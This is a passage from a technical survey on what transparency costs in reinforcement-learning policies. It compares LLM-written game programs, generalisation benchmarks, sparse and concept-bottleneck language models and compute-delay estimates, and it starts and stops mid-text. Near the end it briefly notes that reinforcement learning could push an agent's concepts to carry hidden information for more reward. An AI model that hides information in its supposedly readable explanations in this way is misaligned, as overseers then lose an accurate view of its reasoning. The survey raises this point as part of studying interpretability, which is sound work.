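| Breakout | 353 (1 h 31 min) | 302 (26 h 54 min) | 443 (3 h 8 min) |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 (36 min) | 1,383 (26 h 52 min) | 939 (5 h 39 min) |

The program had the highest score on Pong and fell between the two networks on the other games. Compared with the better network, it had a performance gap of about 0.20 on Breakout and scored 13% fewer points on Space Invaders. The program's scores have no error bars.

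The time savings are less impressive than they look. Kuang and colleagues note that a faster implementation of another deep method scores about 450 on Breakout in 33 minutes, running 32 copies of the game in parallel. Their times also exclude the computation used to train the language model.

The search depended heavily on the feedback the language model received after each attempt. Recordings of play had to fit in the model's input, so they covered only 400 steps of Pong and 15 of Space Invaders. When the model received only the reward from these short recordings, its best Pong program scored 7. The best score rose to 21 when the model received the result of a full game and a comment on how the agent was doing.

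*Code to Control* uses a more general set-up. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on six Atari games with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They used the same prompt for each game and a budget of 20 episodes, one per version of the program. On all six games, the programs outscored PPO networks trained for 100,000 steps. Against PPO networks trained for 20 million steps, they won on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby but lost on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Most searches used fewer than 60,000 steps.

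Each figure is the median, across three runs, of the best single episode in a run. The best of 20 episodes partly reflects luck, so a program's average score would probably be lower. The win on three games is therefore good evidence that the method learns from little play, but weaker evidence that its programs match a network on average.

The programs also did much better than other ways of using the same language model. On Pong, the best program scored +18, compared with −17 when the model chose every action itself and −19 when it wrote a simulation of the game and used that to plan. The program took 11 microseconds to choose an action, compared with 77 for the PPO network and more than a second for the language model.

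The best Pong program is short enough to describe completely. It predicts the ball's height five steps ahead:

predicted height = current height + 5 × change in height per step

The policy moves the paddle towards the ball's predicted height and stops within four pixels of it. The previous version moved towards the ball's current height and scored −8 because the paddle kept arriving late. Adding the prediction and narrowing the stopping distance from eight pixels to four raised the score by 26 points in one revision.

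Across all the Atari runs, 72% of episodes scored below the best program found so far in the same run. The code never crashed or returned an invalid action, so the low scores came from revisions that made the program play worse. Ahmed and colleagues always revised the latest version, even after a bad change, so a search that returned to earlier versions might do better with the same number of attempts.

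### Written features for simulated robots

Robots need precise numbers for each motor, which language models are poor at guessing. For the MuJoCo tasks, Ahmed and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.8, a larger model, write 14 formulas that calculate features such as forward speed, the combined angle of the back leg's joints, or a wave that repeats with time. They then used the augmented random search of Mania and colleagues to find the weights that turn these features into motor commands. They repeated this with six sets of features and kept the best result.

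The table compares the returns with those of two planning methods. In one, a language model writes a program that predicts how the robot will move, and a planner uses the predictions to choose actions. In the other, the planner uses the real simulator. The last column gives the results Mania and colleagues obtained by applying the same weight search to the raw state.

| Task | Written features | Planning, written model | Planning, real simulator | Raw state |
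|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 321 | −11 | 318 | 361 |
| Hopper | 1,155 | 57 | 229 | 3,306 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | −87 | 893 | 5,024 |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 32 | 335 | 4,205 |
| Ant | 1,004 | 448 | 1,305 | 2,072 |

Across ten tasks, the written features beat two planning methods of the first kind on nine, and planning with the real simulator on six. They also beat a deep method that learns from fixed recordings on all ten. But planning with the real simulator is a weak baseline, since it loses badly even with a perfect model of the robot, and the comparison includes no conventionally trained PPO or SAC network. SAC reached about 11,500 on HalfCheetah in Mania and colleagues' comparison, which would put the program's performance loss at roughly 0.66.

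Some of the returns also don't represent walking, because Hopper and Walker2d, like Humanoid, reward the robot for staying upright. In 1,000 steps, the Hopper program moved the robot only 1.5 metres and the Walker2d program 3.1 metres. HalfCheetah has no such reward, and its program moved the robot 213 metres.

The written features may have lowered the return, since the raw state did better on all five tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because the budgets and simulator versions may differ. The HalfCheetah features include the back foot's angle only as part of a sum with the thigh and shin angles. No choice of weights on these features can make the robot respond to the foot alone, while a weighted sum of the raw state can. The search created this limit in the language. Ahmed and colleagues didn't ask the model to revise its features after seeing the returns, so it couldn't correct the omission.

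### Pure-code policies for text games

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared game-playing programs to language models that choose each move themselves. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a fairly small Google model, wrote a separate Python program for each of 16 one-player text games, such as Sudoku, Minesweeper and 2048. The search kept a tree of program versions and chose which one to revise next by balancing good results against untried ideas. A program scored 0 if it made an illegal move and otherwise 0.5 plus half of its reward, so legal play took priority over reward. The search took 89 rounds on average.

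| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Program | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2-High | 0.844 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.707 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 0.635 |

The program had a higher average than GPT-5.2-High, an OpenAI model set to reason at length, but scored higher in only three games, lower in five and the same in eight. Its lead depends on Peg Jump, where it scored 1.000. GPT-5.2-High scored 0.429 in that game, partly because more than a fifth of its moves were illegal. Without Peg Jump, GPT-5.2-High would lead by 0.872 to 0.861. Its scores are also less reliable, because Lou and colleagues ran it only five times per game to limit the expense, compared with 20 times for the program.

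The difference in running costs is much clearer. Testing the two GPT-5.2 versions cost about $640, while running the finished programs cost almost nothing.

The experiment shows that a small language model can often play better by writing a program than a larger one can by choosing moves directly. It doesn't measure the performance lost to transparency, because none of the opponents was a network trained on these games. Newer models have since superseded the language models in this comparison, and they might well beat the programs, though they might also write better ones.

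Lou and colleagues left two-player games out of this test because complete programs for them are much harder to learn. A good player has to consider the opponent's replies, which often means searching many possible continuations during the game. A program could do this, but it would also need an accurate simulation of the rules. Its code might be readable, but its individual moves could still be hard to follow because each one could depend on thousands of simulated positions.

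For two-player games, the language model instead chose the moves, and generated code was used only to reject illegal ones. This improved play, but the policy is no more transparent than the language model.

### What the programs receive

All the Atari programs receive ready-made object lists from OCAtari, while the DQN and PPO networks that Kuang and colleagues used for comparison learn from pixels. The gap between their scores therefore doesn't isolate the effect of using code.

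People also supplied some of the strategy. Kuang and colleagues divided each policy into functions, such as one that predicts the ball's path and another that moves the paddle. For Breakout, they listed the value of each row of bricks and explained that a tunnel through the bricks lets the ball bounce among the most valuable ones. The starting code already contained the complete function for moving the paddle. But the model did infer some facts, such as the position of the right-hand wall, which it deduced correctly from a recorded bounce when the researchers left it out.

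The prompt in *Code to Control* gives no strategy for any particular game, but it includes advice to act on where objects are going, because acting on where they are is too late. The revision that fixed the Pong program did exactly this. The advice applies to many games, so it helps much less than a game-specific plan would, but we can't tell how much the result depended on it without a test that removes it.

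The language model's prior knowledge is harder to account for. Its training data almost certainly includes discussions of Pong, Minesweeper and Sudoku, and probably complete programs that play them. Lou and colleagues included each game's name and description in the prompt, so the model could recall a known method instead of discovering one. A PPO network starts with random weights and learns everything from play. Comparing the methods by the number of game steps they used therefore ignores most of what the language model had already learned.

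This prior knowledge helps a developer who only wants a good readable policy. It matters more for predicting how well the method will work on a new task. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that performance could fall on tasks unlike those in the model's training data. Researchers could measure any drop by renaming the objects in a familiar game and changing its rules, so that a remembered strategy no longer works.

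### Whether people can still read the code

Kuang and colleagues tracked the size of their programs during the search. The Pong program grew from 49 lines to 131, and the number of independent paths through it rose from 2 to 16. The final Breakout and Space Invaders programs had 24 and 28 paths. Revisions sometimes shortened a program. For example, the Breakout program fell from 134 lines to 125 while its score improved.

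Longer programs don't always score much higher. The short Pong program from *Code to Control* scored 18 and the 131-line one scored 21, a difference of 7% of the game's 42-point range. The test conditions differed, but a developer might reasonably prefer the short program if people have to check it.

The Minesweeper program from *AutoHarness* shows the strengths and weaknesses of long generated code. Its main function runs to more than 200 lines, excluding helper functions. It opens a square near the centre, then looks for squares that must be safe, and guesses only when it finds none. The comments explain each stage, and anyone who knows Minesweeper can follow the plan.

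Tracing one move by hand would be much harder. One rule compares each numbered square that still has unknown neighbours with every other such square. With 20 of these squares, each pass takes 380 comparisons, and the program may need several passes. The code also assumes the board has ten mines, which affects its guesses about squares far from any number. A reader can find this assumption and change it, but could easily miss it among 200 lines.

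Comments in a program can mislead its readers. The best Pong program of Kuang and colleagues subtracts the ball's predicted height from the height of the paddle's centre, and chooses action 2 if the result is clearly positive. Larger numbers are lower on the screen in this game, so a positive result means that the paddle is below the ball and should move up. Yet the comment beside action 2 reads "Move down". If that were correct, the paddle would move away from the ball and the program could hardly have won 21–0. The researchers' instructions already contained the wrong label, and it remained through eleven rounds of revision because the score depends only on the action's number. A reader has to run the program or look up the action in the game's documentation to find out which way the paddle moves.

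## Whether transparent policies generalise better

Some researchers accept a lower return from a transparent policy because they expect it to cope better when the task changes. They reason that a short program has little room to memorise details that hold only during training, which is the regularisation argument applied to changed environments. To test this, researchers train transparent and opaque policies on one set of race tracks, mazes or levels, then run both without further training on new ones outside the training range, called out-of-distribution tasks.

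A transparent policy that does worse than a network on the training task can still do better on a new task if it generalises better. Suppose the policy earns 80% of the network's return above random play on the training task. If it keeps 90% of that on a new task, it earns 72% of the network's original return, and it outperforms the network if the network keeps less than 72%.

### Racing on new tracks

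*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) re-examines four papers that had found programs to generalise better than networks. Two of the papers used the racing simulator TORCS. In 2018, Verma and colleagues trained networks and NDPS programs on two tracks and tested them on two new tracks for each training track. In every run, the programs completed all four new tracks and the networks crashed on all four.

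*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced PROPEL, reports that networks crashed significantly more often on new tracks than PROPEL's programs did. The paper's decision trees generally fell between the two. Even PROPEL's generalisation "leaves much room for improvement", according to the paper.

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the networks crashed on sharper turns because they drove faster than the programs, not because they were networks. They therefore changed the reward for each step, which is

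β × V × cos θ − V × |sin θ| − V × |d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. The first term rewards progress and the other two penalise drifting. The original reward has β = 1, and the cautious version has β = 0.5. For a car pointing straight along the track, the formula simplifies to V × (β − |d|). When d is 0.6, the original reward is 0.4 × V, so driving faster earns more. The cautious reward is −0.1 × V, so driving faster makes the penalty larger.

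The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The brackets show how many of the networks that had learned the training track also completed the new one.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier training track | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
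| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

With the cautious reward, most networks completed the new tracks. Networks trained on Aalborg also beat the program's time on all three tracks, but those trained on the easier track were slower than the program on every track and less reliable on new ones.

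Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easier track, and only 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg. A developer can discard the failures without testing them on new tracks, but still has to train them. Rajabpour and colleagues also did not retrain the original network or rerun PROPEL. They took the original network's results from Verma and colleagues, so other differences in training may have contributed to the improvement. They conjecture that faster NDPS and PROPEL programs, if the search found them, would also crash on new tracks.

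### Larger grids in Karel

Karel is a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. In 2021, Trivedi and colleagues introduced LEAPS, a method that generates short programs to control it. LEAPS first learns to represent programs as lists of numbers, so that programs with similar behaviour have similar lists. It then searches among these lists for a program with a high return. Trivedi and colleagues trained programs and networks on 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grids and tested them on 100 × 100 grids.

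The programs could check only whether the cells in front and to each side were clear and whether a marker was present. One network was convolutional and received the whole grid. Another received the same limited inputs as the programs and used an LSTM to remember earlier steps.

Rajabpour and colleagues kept the limited view but replaced the LSTM with a simpler network of 32 hidden units. They also gave the network the robot's last action, which matters because a robot halfway up a staircase can sense exactly the same surroundings as one halfway down. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average return on the small grid, then on the large one.

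| Task | LEAPS program | Convolutional network | LSTM network | Simple network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

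The simple network matched or beat the program on every task and grid size. In Maze, an agent that sees only nearby cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. An agent that sees the whole grid can instead learn responses to particular layouts.

This result took some tuning. Rajabpour and colleagues searched a range of settings with 216 possible combinations, and they report only five that transferred perfectly on four of the five tasks. The simple network is also easier to inspect than most, because four yes/no readings and five possible last actions give it only about 80 possible inputs, so a person could print its whole policy as a table. The Karel programs are therefore readable partly because they use a small set of inputs, which a network can also use.

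### Leaving a tight parking space

The fourth paper, by Inala and colleagues (2020), represents a policy as a state machine, which stays in one mode until a condition moves it to the next. To leave a parking space, a car might drive forwards and left until it is too close to the car in front, then backwards and right, repeating this until it can pull out. Inala and colleagues claimed that such policies generalise better than neural networks.

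Rajabpour and colleagues trained both kinds of policy on spaces between 12 and 13.5 units long and tested them on tighter spaces of 11 to 12 units. The original benchmark checked only whether a policy was safe, so they added a reward for approaching and reaching the exit and a large penalty for unsafe moves. Their network was a DQN with one hidden layer of 64 units.

| Measure | State machines | Networks |
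|---|---|---|
| Average success, training spaces | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter spaces | 16% | 18% |
| Policies that solved all 100 training cases | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Policies that solved all 100 test cases | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The changes to the network's training did not make it generalise reliably on this task. The state machines lost much less of their success rate, and two of them were the only policies that solved every test case. But the average state machine still failed in 84% of the tighter spaces, so neither design is a dependable way to learn the task.

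### What the earlier comparisons mixed together

In the original Karel comparison, the programs differed from the convolutional network in form and also received far less information. When Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited view, the programs' advantage disappeared. In TORCS, both kinds of policy were trained on the same reward, but the program search was worse at maximising it, so the programs drove more slowly and safely. When the reward discouraged speed, most of the successfully trained networks were just as safe.

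These experiments show that an agent doesn't need to be a program to generalise on these tasks, but not that the form of the policy makes no difference. To show that, Rajabpour and colleagues would also have had to give the Karel programs the whole grid, or find racing programs as fast as the original networks, and test whether those programs still generalised.

Programs may also make it easier to find the right inputs. For the Aalborg program, the search selected two of the 29 sensors, while an ordinary network uses every input it receives unless a person removes some or it learns to ignore them. This advantage doesn't apply in Karel, because the language's designers had already chosen what the programs could sense.

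### A maze that needs a queue

Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that common benchmarks understate the value of programs because networks can solve most of the tasks too. They propose tasks that need a data structure networks struggle to learn, such as a stack or queue. Their example is SparseMaze, a grid with wide corridors and few walls, where following a wall no longer leads reliably to the goal.

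Breadth-first search solves such a maze with a queue, a list from which the program always takes the oldest entry. In a grid with columns A to C and rows 1 to 3, suppose the agent starts at A1, the goal is C1 and a wall blocks B1.

1. The program takes A1 and adds its only open neighbour, A2.
2. It takes A2 and adds A3 and B2.
3. It takes A3 and adds B3.
4. It takes B2 and adds C2.
5. It takes B3 and adds C3, then takes C2 and adds C1.
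6. It takes C3, which has no new neighbours, and then C1, the goal.

The program stores the route to each cell, so it can now return A2, B2, C2, C1. It examines every cell two moves away before any cell three moves away, so the first route it finds to the goal is a shortest one. The same few lines work on a grid of any size, although the list of visited cells grows with the grid.

A language model, Qwen 2.5-Coder, wrote such a program after 21 rounds of FunSearch. The program solved all ten test mazes at the training size, 20 × 20, and all ten at 100 × 100. A PPO network with a GRU, a memory similar to an LSTM, had an average score of 0.09 at the training size and 0.11 on the larger mazes. The network never learned the original task, so its low score on the larger mazes is little evidence of how well it generalises.

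The comparison also appears to repeat the problem that Rajabpour and colleagues found in earlier work. They describe an agent that senses only nearby cells, but the published program reads the complete map and the goal's position. It plans the whole route before moving, which an agent with a limited view can't do. A fair test would give the network the map too, or require the program to explore.

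### Modified Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* presents HackAtari, a set of modified Atari games, most of which should be no harder than the originals. The researchers trained agents on the original games, usually for 200 million frames, and tested them on modified versions of 17 games. They also asked people to play both versions of 15 of the games. People scored higher on the modified version in 13 games and lower in two.

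The table shows typical scores for two unconstrained networks before and after the change. IMPALA is a deep method designed to train on many machines at once, and its network is more complex than the standard Atari network.

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | player has a new colour | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | ball and paddle have a new colour | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
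| Freeway | all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Pong | opponent stops as the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo | no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

The Pong change targets the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues found in SCoBots. IMPALA scored much lower than PPO on ordinary Pong but much higher on the modified version, so an unconstrained network can also combine a lower training score with greater robustness. A low training score doesn't guarantee robustness, though, as another deep method, C51, fell from 5 on ordinary Pong to −13 on the modified version.

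SCoBots with decision trees lost the least performance of any agent tested, about 20% overall and less than 30% on nine of the 15 games that people also played. Agents that act on objects were largely unaffected by new colours, but all of them performed much worse after most changes to the gameplay.

Transparent policies resist colour changes because of their input, not because they are readable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes a way to mask the irrelevant background before a frame reaches an ordinary convolutional network. In the HackAtari tests, a network that saw only the objects' silhouettes scored 96 on Boxing with or without the colour change, and on Breakout it scored 259 before the change and 256 after, although its policy was as opaque as PPO's. When the two boxers swapped starting positions, its score fell to −65, while PPO's fell only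 to 57.

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (*JAXtari*, 2026) rebuilt many Atari games in faster software and found that PPO agents had similar drops in performance on 15 of them, even when a change made the game simpler. They caution that some modifications change the objective or the best strategy, which makes scores hard to compare. In Kangaroo, for example, removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them. The agent's score of zero shows that it had not learned to reach the joey, but a person who climbs to the joey also misses the points for the monkeys.

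### How much of the lost score generalisation repays

The programs drove more slowly than the original racing networks in training, but made up for this by finishing four new tracks on which the networks crashed. Against the cautious networks trained on Aalborg, the program's lap took 10% longer in training. The gap grew to 20% on Ruudskogen but shrank to about 2% on Alpine-2.

In Karel, the programs averaged 0.74 on the small grids, above the convolutional network's 0.70, so they had no deficit to make up. Against the simple network, counting random play as zero, the programs' deficit grew from 0.19 on the small grids to 0.34 on the large ones. Parking is the most favourable case for transparent policies against a retrained network. On the same assumption, the state machines' deficit there fell from 0.70 to 0.11, so generalisation made up most of it.

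Whether SCoBots generalise better depends on the network they are compared with. Suppose SCoBots lost 20% of their score on a modified game, which is their average loss, and a network trained only on the original game lost half. SCoBots would then match or beat the network only if they had scored at least 62.5% of its score on the original game. Delfosse and colleagues suggest varying a game's colours and rules during training, and their software can run 100 million steps of PPO from pixels in under an hour. Networks trained this way would be a harder test for transparent policies than networks trained on only one version of each game.

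## What is known about the cost at the scale of frontier models

No one appears to have published results from training any of the five transparent designs as a reinforcement-learning policy at the scale of a frontier language model. Evidence about how the performance loss changes with size comes mainly from a few language models that researchers built to be readable. Nearly all of this evidence is about how well a model predicts or classifies text, not how much reward an agent earns.

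### The largest transparent agents

The table gives one of the largest examples of each design.

| Design | Example | Size of the policy | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention bottleneck | Mott and colleagues | over 2 million parameters | 57 Atari games |
| Prototypes | Vamshi and Yang | small trained network with a new last layer | six games and control tasks |
| Concept bottleneck | Delfosse and colleagues | two layers of 64 units, copied into a tree | nine Atari games, 20 million frames each |
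| Decision tree | Bastani and colleagues | 9,757 nodes | HalfCheetah |
| Program | Lou and colleagues | up to 200 lines or more | 16 text games, one program each |

Some partly readable agents trained for longer, such as those of Emunds and colleagues, which had a billion frames on Crafter.

Llama3-8B, a 2024 language model from Meta, is small by frontier standards, but it has 8 billion parameters, about 4,000 times as many as the attention agent. At each step it chooses among about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while an Atari agent has at most 18 actions. A language model can also write code, answer questions and use software, but most transparent agents learned only one task. The attention agent that Mott and colleagues trained on all 57 games at once is an exception.

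Developers can avoid this gap in size by having an opaque language model write a readable program, as in *AutoHarness*. Making the language model itself readable would require changing its architecture or training. Developers usually train a language model to predict text before applying reinforcement learning, so any performance lost in that first stage would probably carry over to the finished agent.

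### Setting most of the weights to zero

Each neuron in an ordinary language model connects to thousands of others, which makes any single computation hard to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes small models trained to work with nearly all of these connections missing. After each training step, the method keeps only the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero, which leaves about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

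Gao and colleagues trained the models to predict Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its error below a set level. The circuits that remained had about a sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted code equally well.

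The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another identifies its type, and an attention step copies the type to the end of the text. Another circuit counts brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and cause mistakes, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a plausible description of the circuit.

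Each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the researchers chose the three they studied because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives broader support, reporting that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that these sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute, for both training and use, than dense models of comparable capability. This is partly because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software could recover some of the loss. But even a chip designed for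 sparse models would need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately, so Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models can't become as efficient as dense ones.

Gao and colleagues found that larger sparse models with the same number of nonzero weights were both more capable and easier to interpret. However, the problem of keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still unsolved. Training on more data improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers consider it infeasible to build frontier models this way and suggest using sparse models to study dense ones.

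An earlier design, Anthropic's Softmax Linear Units (2022), made neuron activity sparse rather than the connections between neurons. It applied a softmax inside the network to strengthen the most active neurons relative to the others.

### Adding a layer of named concepts

Concept bottlenecks leave most of the language model unchanged, so they reduce performance much less. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) first describes models that classify text using 208 to 476 named concepts. On four datasets, their accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary network's, and on two of these it was slightly higher.

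The method for labelling the concepts contributed to this result. During training, it sets a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT had proposed that concept for an answer other than the correct one. A positive restaurant review that complains about the prices therefore scores zero for "overpriced". This raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, but the concept scores now partly encode the correct answer and describe the text less accurately.

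Writing text is harder because no short list of concepts contains everything needed to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a concept layer to Llama3-8B alongside a layer of unnamed neurons, similar to the residual channel Zabounidis and colleagues used for robots. The concepts were each dataset's labels, such as world, sport, business and technology for news. From these labels, a reader can see that the model is writing about sport but not why it chose a particular word.

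The next table compares the perplexity of text from this model and from an ordinary fine-tuned Llama3-8B. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, in this case the original Llama3-8B. A value of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Concept model |
|---|---|---|
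| SST2 (film reviews) | 84.7 | 116.2 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| AG News | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia text) | 41.5 | 37.6 |

The concept model's perplexity was higher on three of the four datasets and almost double on Yelp. Sun and colleagues argue that such differences don't matter, since text that isn't fluent can score around 500. They may be right about fluency, but perplexity is a poor guide to whether the text is accurate or useful. Repetitive text can also have a low perplexity.

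Sun and colleagues also trained the unnamed layer to discard information about the named concepts, so that the model had to use the concepts themselves. On DBpedia, changing a concept then produced text on the intended topic in 76% of attempts, up from 21%. But the training raised perplexity on all four datasets, though only slightly on Yelp and AG News.

### Steerling-8B

The largest language model of this kind is probably Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026. In its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs claims that the model performs within range of models trained on two to seven times more data. Steerling-8B learns by filling in missing tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It has about 33,700 named concepts, and an automatic system labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with them.

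Just before the output, Steerling-8B splits its internal state into three parts, so that

score of a token = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

where the unnamed concepts are ones the model learns without labels, and the residual is whatever the other two parts miss. A reader can see exactly how much each part adds to the score. But this module contains only about 4% of the parameters. The other 96% form an ordinary opaque network, which decides how active each concept is, much as the encoder does in PW-Net.

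According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in June 2026, the concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the model's predictions. That figure combines named and unnamed concepts. If the named concepts contribute 7 points to a token's score, the unnamed ones 1 and the residual 1, the share is 8/9, or 89%. Swapping the named and unnamed contributions leaves the share at 89%, but a reader would understand far less. Guide Labs tried removing the residual, which would have made the share 100%, but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

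One objection to *Steerling-8B*, raised in a forum post, is that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The sum above partly addresses this, because every active concept changes the scores. It is harder to establish whether a concept means what its name suggests. When Guide Labs strengthened concepts after the main training run, the text moved towards them on average, but about a third of the concepts never became active, a problem the company links to rarer concepts. Extra training improved the average results.

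Guide Labs also made the closest available comparison of scaling with and without a readable part. It trained matched models of several sizes at several compute budgets and concluded that the concept module adds "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". For models that predict the next token, prediction error (loss) fell in proportion to compute^(−0.060) without the module and compute^(−0.070) with it, so the models with the module started with higher loss but improved faster as compute increased.

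Guide Labs attributes at least part of this faster improvement to a handicap at small sizes. The concept module made up 89% of the smallest model's parameters, which hurt the smallest models' performance and made the larger ones look better by comparison. The fitted curves predict that models with concepts would eventually overtake ordinary ones, with a minimum possible loss of 1.19 instead of 1.86. That prediction is risky to rely on because the matched runs used at most about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's compute.

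Small differences in loss can also correspond to large differences in compute. With an exponent of −0.060, a model whose loss is 1% higher than another's needs about 18% more compute to match it, and one whose loss is 5% higher needs about 2.3 times as much. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, while the forecast based on the small models was 2.61. With the exponent for its own type of model (−0.072), closing that gap would take roughly 1.8 times the compute. Its training data differed from that of the small models, which may explain the gap, but the forecast's error is too large to rule out a moderate penalty.

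Guide Labs compared the full-size Steerling-8B with other organisations' models, but not with a matched model that had no concept module. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six models trained with 2 to 16 times more compute averaged from 48.2% to 67.3%. It beat two of the six, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but both would have had higher averages than Steerling-8B without GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Steerling-8B's GSM8K score had risen from 14.0% to 44.4% after extra training that included mathematical text. The seven models also learned from different data, so their scores don't show how much the concept module reduced performance.

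Guide Labs stopped at supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and leaves training on rewards to future work.

### Converting extra compute into delay

The performance cost is hard to apply to language models, because they have no single return and random play isn't a useful baseline. The compute-equivalent cost, written m below, works for any measure of performance.

A developer can also think of m as a delay. If the compute used to train frontier models grows g-fold each year, it will be g^t times as large after t years. A transparent model can match today's best ordinary model once g^t = m, which gives

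delay in years = ln m / ln g

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that g is about 5. The table also shows the delay if growth slows to 3-fold a year.

| Compute-equivalent cost | Delay, 5-fold growth | Delay, 3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3 weeks | 1 month |
| 2 | 5 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 6.3 years |

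The penalty that Gao and colleagues estimate for sparse models would mean a delay of roughly three to four years at the current rate of growth. But their estimate comes from small models trained on Python code, and they don't expect the method to reach the frontier.

The formula assumes that compute keeps growing at a constant rate, that the transparent developer has as much of it as its competitors, and that m is the same for large models as for small ones. It also leaves out improvements in algorithms. If these made training three times more efficient each year for both kinds of model, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year, and the delay for m = 100 would fall to 1.7 years. If the improvements worked only for ordinary models, the transparent ones would fall further behind.

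A model that costs 100 times more to run than its competitors will still be uncompetitive in three years, because the others will have improved too. The extra compute also slows reinforcement learning, because the agent has to act many times to produce its own training data.

### Why the penalty might shrink or grow

Guide Labs expects its concept module's share of the parameters to fall from 4% to below 1% at frontier scale, because the module grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest of the network grows with the square of the width times the number of layers. This assumes that the list of concepts stays the same length, but Guide Labs hopes to extend it to millions of concepts. An agent that does many kinds of work may well need a longer list than a model trained on one kind of text.

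The search for programs might improve with scale, because a more capable language model can write better code, but the finished program could still become too long to read. Kohler and colleagues observed that policies tend to be less simple when the state contains more numbers, which is a problem for trees and formulas. A language-model agent may receive thousands of tokens at once, and nobody has a ready-made object list for a legal contract or a large software project.

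Some tasks may also have no simple solution. Gao and colleagues expect that their method would produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour, even under optimistic assumptions. They add that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". In that case, extra compute could not make a model readable without reducing its performance.

The penalty may also be less reliable explanations, with no change in the score. In the last third of Steerling-8B's main training run, the named and unnamed concepts began to carry overlapping information, a problem that Guide Labs had not seen in its small test runs. The company reduced the overlap by about a fifth with further training. Reinforcement learning could create similar pressure, because an agent may earn more reward if its concepts carry useful hidden information.

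### Matched scaling curves

Researchers could measure the performance penalty by training a transparent policy and an unconstrained one on the same tasks with increasing amounts of compute. Each pair would need the same inputs, equal tuning effort and several random seeds. At each level of compute, they would try several model sizes, since a small model trained for longer sometimes beats a larger one. The compute counted for the transparent policy would include any used for a teacher, automatic labels or failed searches.

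They would then plot return against compute for both policies and measure how much further along the compute axis the transparent one has to go to reach the same return. In this invented example, the penalty grows:

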